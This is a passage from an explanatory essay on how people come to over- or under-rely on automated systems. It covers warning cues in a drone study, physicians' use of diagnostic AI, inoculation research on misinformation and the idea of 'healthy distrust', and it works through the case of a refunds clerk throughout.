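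People who got no cue hardly reacted to the storm. They inspected 15% of the pictures themselves before it and 22% afterwards, although the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. Another group saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if they relied on the drone at least twice in three checkpoints during the storm. That group inspected 63% of the pictures themselves. A warning sign, a sound and a cartoon face on the drone had smaller effects, perhaps because only the message referred to the choice people were making.

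The group that saw the message scored 0.92 on *d′* during the storm, compared with 0.38 for the group without a cue. But this *d′* measures how well the person and the drone found potholes together. It would rise if people handed fewer pictures to a drone that was guessing, so it isn't evidence that they could tell the drone's right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy was 72% with the message and 60% without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. The cue appeared only when it was right, so people who obeyed it blindly would have done as well as people who thought about it.

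The method works only if someone knows when the system is worse than its user. The insurer knows that the system is worse than the clerk on cancelled policies, so it could show her a message when she accepts several of them unchecked. But it could also use that knowledge to send her every cancelled policy to calculate herself, and then her trust in the system wouldn't matter for those policies. The message is more useful where the choice has to stay with the user, as with a driver who can switch the automation on and off.

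Okamura and Yamada's method could also correct too little trust, by alerting the clerk when she keeps recalculating figures that the program almost never gets wrong. They tested it only on excessive trust, so we don't yet know how people would react to a machine's message telling them to trust it more.

### When people rely too little

Most of these remedies aim to make people rely less on automated systems. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied under-reliance less, although it can do as much harm. For example, a doctor who rejects a system's correct diagnosis can harm a patient as much as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

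Chanda and colleagues emphasise the physicians who gave up right answers, which happened in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong. But in 171 other cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of those the physician did not take CORA's answer. Physicians therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers by relying on CORA too little as by relying on it too much. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have got about 87.5% right instead of 82.6%.

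*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an even clearer case from 2024. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but access to it barely improved physicians' answers.

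Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to this trial and used the same cases. The system compares the clinician's reasoning with the AI's, lists where they agree and disagree, and comments on each diagnosis. Clinicians using it scored close to the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit the design rather than a better model. That is plausible, but the two trials involved different physicians. The earlier trial also only gave physicians access to a model, while Everett's system showed every clinician an analysis, and simply reading it may explain much of the result.

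People may also accept a system more readily if they keep some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. Adjustments suit forecasts better than refunds, since a clerk who changes a correct refund of £412.60 to £415 makes it wrong. She might get a similar sense of control from being able to add a note or send a figure back with a question.

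If she distrusts the program because of one bad week, her manager can show her its full record and explain what caused the errors. He should do this separately for each type of policy, so that she doesn't also start accepting more cancellations. A remedy for under-reliance can fail in the same way as a disclaimer, by shifting her acceptance of every figure in the same direction.

### Whether to adopt a zero-trust mindset

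Wylde's 2025 proposal on disinformation is for people to start with distrustful beliefs about each piece of information and then verify it. Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned people to this mindset and measured how they treated right and wrong AI answers. The advice combines an attitude with an action, and the two may have different effects. A clerk who recalculates a refund gets new information about whether the figure is right, which suspicion alone doesn't provide.

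Suppose suspicion alone made her reject 10% more of the program's wrong figures and 5% more of its right ones. In 1,000 files from a program that is right 95% of the time, she would stop five more errors, saving £2,000 at £400 each. She would also send back about 48 more correct refunds, which would cost about £1,400 if a specialist charges £30 to rework each one. If the program were right 98% of the time, she would stop only two more errors and save £800, while the extra rework would cost £1,470.

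The nearest evidence comes from research on fake news. Some researchers try to teach people to recognise manipulation by having them spread misinformation in a game, a method they call inoculation. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of two such games, Bad News and Go Viral!. When the true and false news items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false.

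Other kinds of training and warning have had a similar effect. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and co-authors (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

Defenders of inoculation have replied with new data. Leder and co-authors, who include developers of the games, reported in 2024 that players' discernment improved when they also did exercises with feedback on their answers. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Simchon and co-authors applied signal detection theory to a much larger set of inoculation experiments. They concluded that inoculation improves discrimination without making people generally more inclined to call news unreliable. Sander van der Linden, a leading advocate of inoculation, co-wrote the meta-analysis, but it used the method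 that critics had asked for.

The two sides disagree about what existing training achieves, but both would count a general rise in suspicion as a failure. The feedback result seems the most useful for the refunds office, since it suggests that people need to find out which of their doubts were justified. Refunds also differ from news because a wrong refund may look exactly like a right one, while false headlines often contain signs of manipulation that people can learn to recognise.

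One result does favour the sceptics. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who reported more trust in the AI followed more of its wrong ingredient choices, but trust was not significantly linked to how often they followed its right ones. This could mean that lower trust protected people from bad advice without making them reject much good advice. It could also mean that people who knew more about food noticed the AI's errors and so trusted it less. In that case, telling people who know less about food to trust the AI less would not give them the knowledge to spot its errors.

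### Healthy distrust as a lasting attitude

Paaßen and colleagues defend distrust on grounds that don't depend on how often a system errs. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified, careful attitude towards particular uses of AI. Better design shouldn't be enough to win over someone whose interests the system works against, as in their example of the health insurer. A customer whose insurer profits from low refunds has this reason for distrust however accurate past refunds were. Paaßen and colleagues add that distrust may be necessary before such a person can build any meaningful trust.

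Lucas and colleagues apply a related argument to workers. People tend to assume that a machine was built for a decent purpose, even when its developers' motives were selfish or malicious. For example, a company might upgrade familiar equipment to a new version that collects sensitive data about the people who use it. Nothing in the machine's performance would reveal this, so Lucas and colleagues recommend that workers remain somewhat cautious about developers' intentions.

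Staying vigilant also has practical value because programs change, thieves learn the rules, and people tend to look less closely after a long run of right answers. A clerk who stays a little distrustful might notice a change that a more trusting colleague would miss.

The case against distrust is that it takes a lot of time and effort if she acts on it and does little if she doesn't. Checking all sixty files would still take ten hours. If she has the system ask for approval more often, fatigue will make her read each request less carefully. Someone who dismisses a good system also loses its help. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would have stayed at 70.8% if they had ignored CORA.

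Professionals may also need less protection against over-reliance than laboratory results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians in real consultations had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians who worked without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

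Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "distrust" for both the customer and the clerk. Healthy distrust suits the customer, whose interests conflict with the insurer's and who has only a few refunds to consider. She can ask how the insurer calculated the amount and who audits the program. The clerk handles fifteen thousand refunds a year, and few people could stay suspicious through all of them. The clerk can share the customer's doubts about the insurer's motives and still pay most refunds as calculated. Three random checks a day would maintain some scrutiny even when she feels no distrust.
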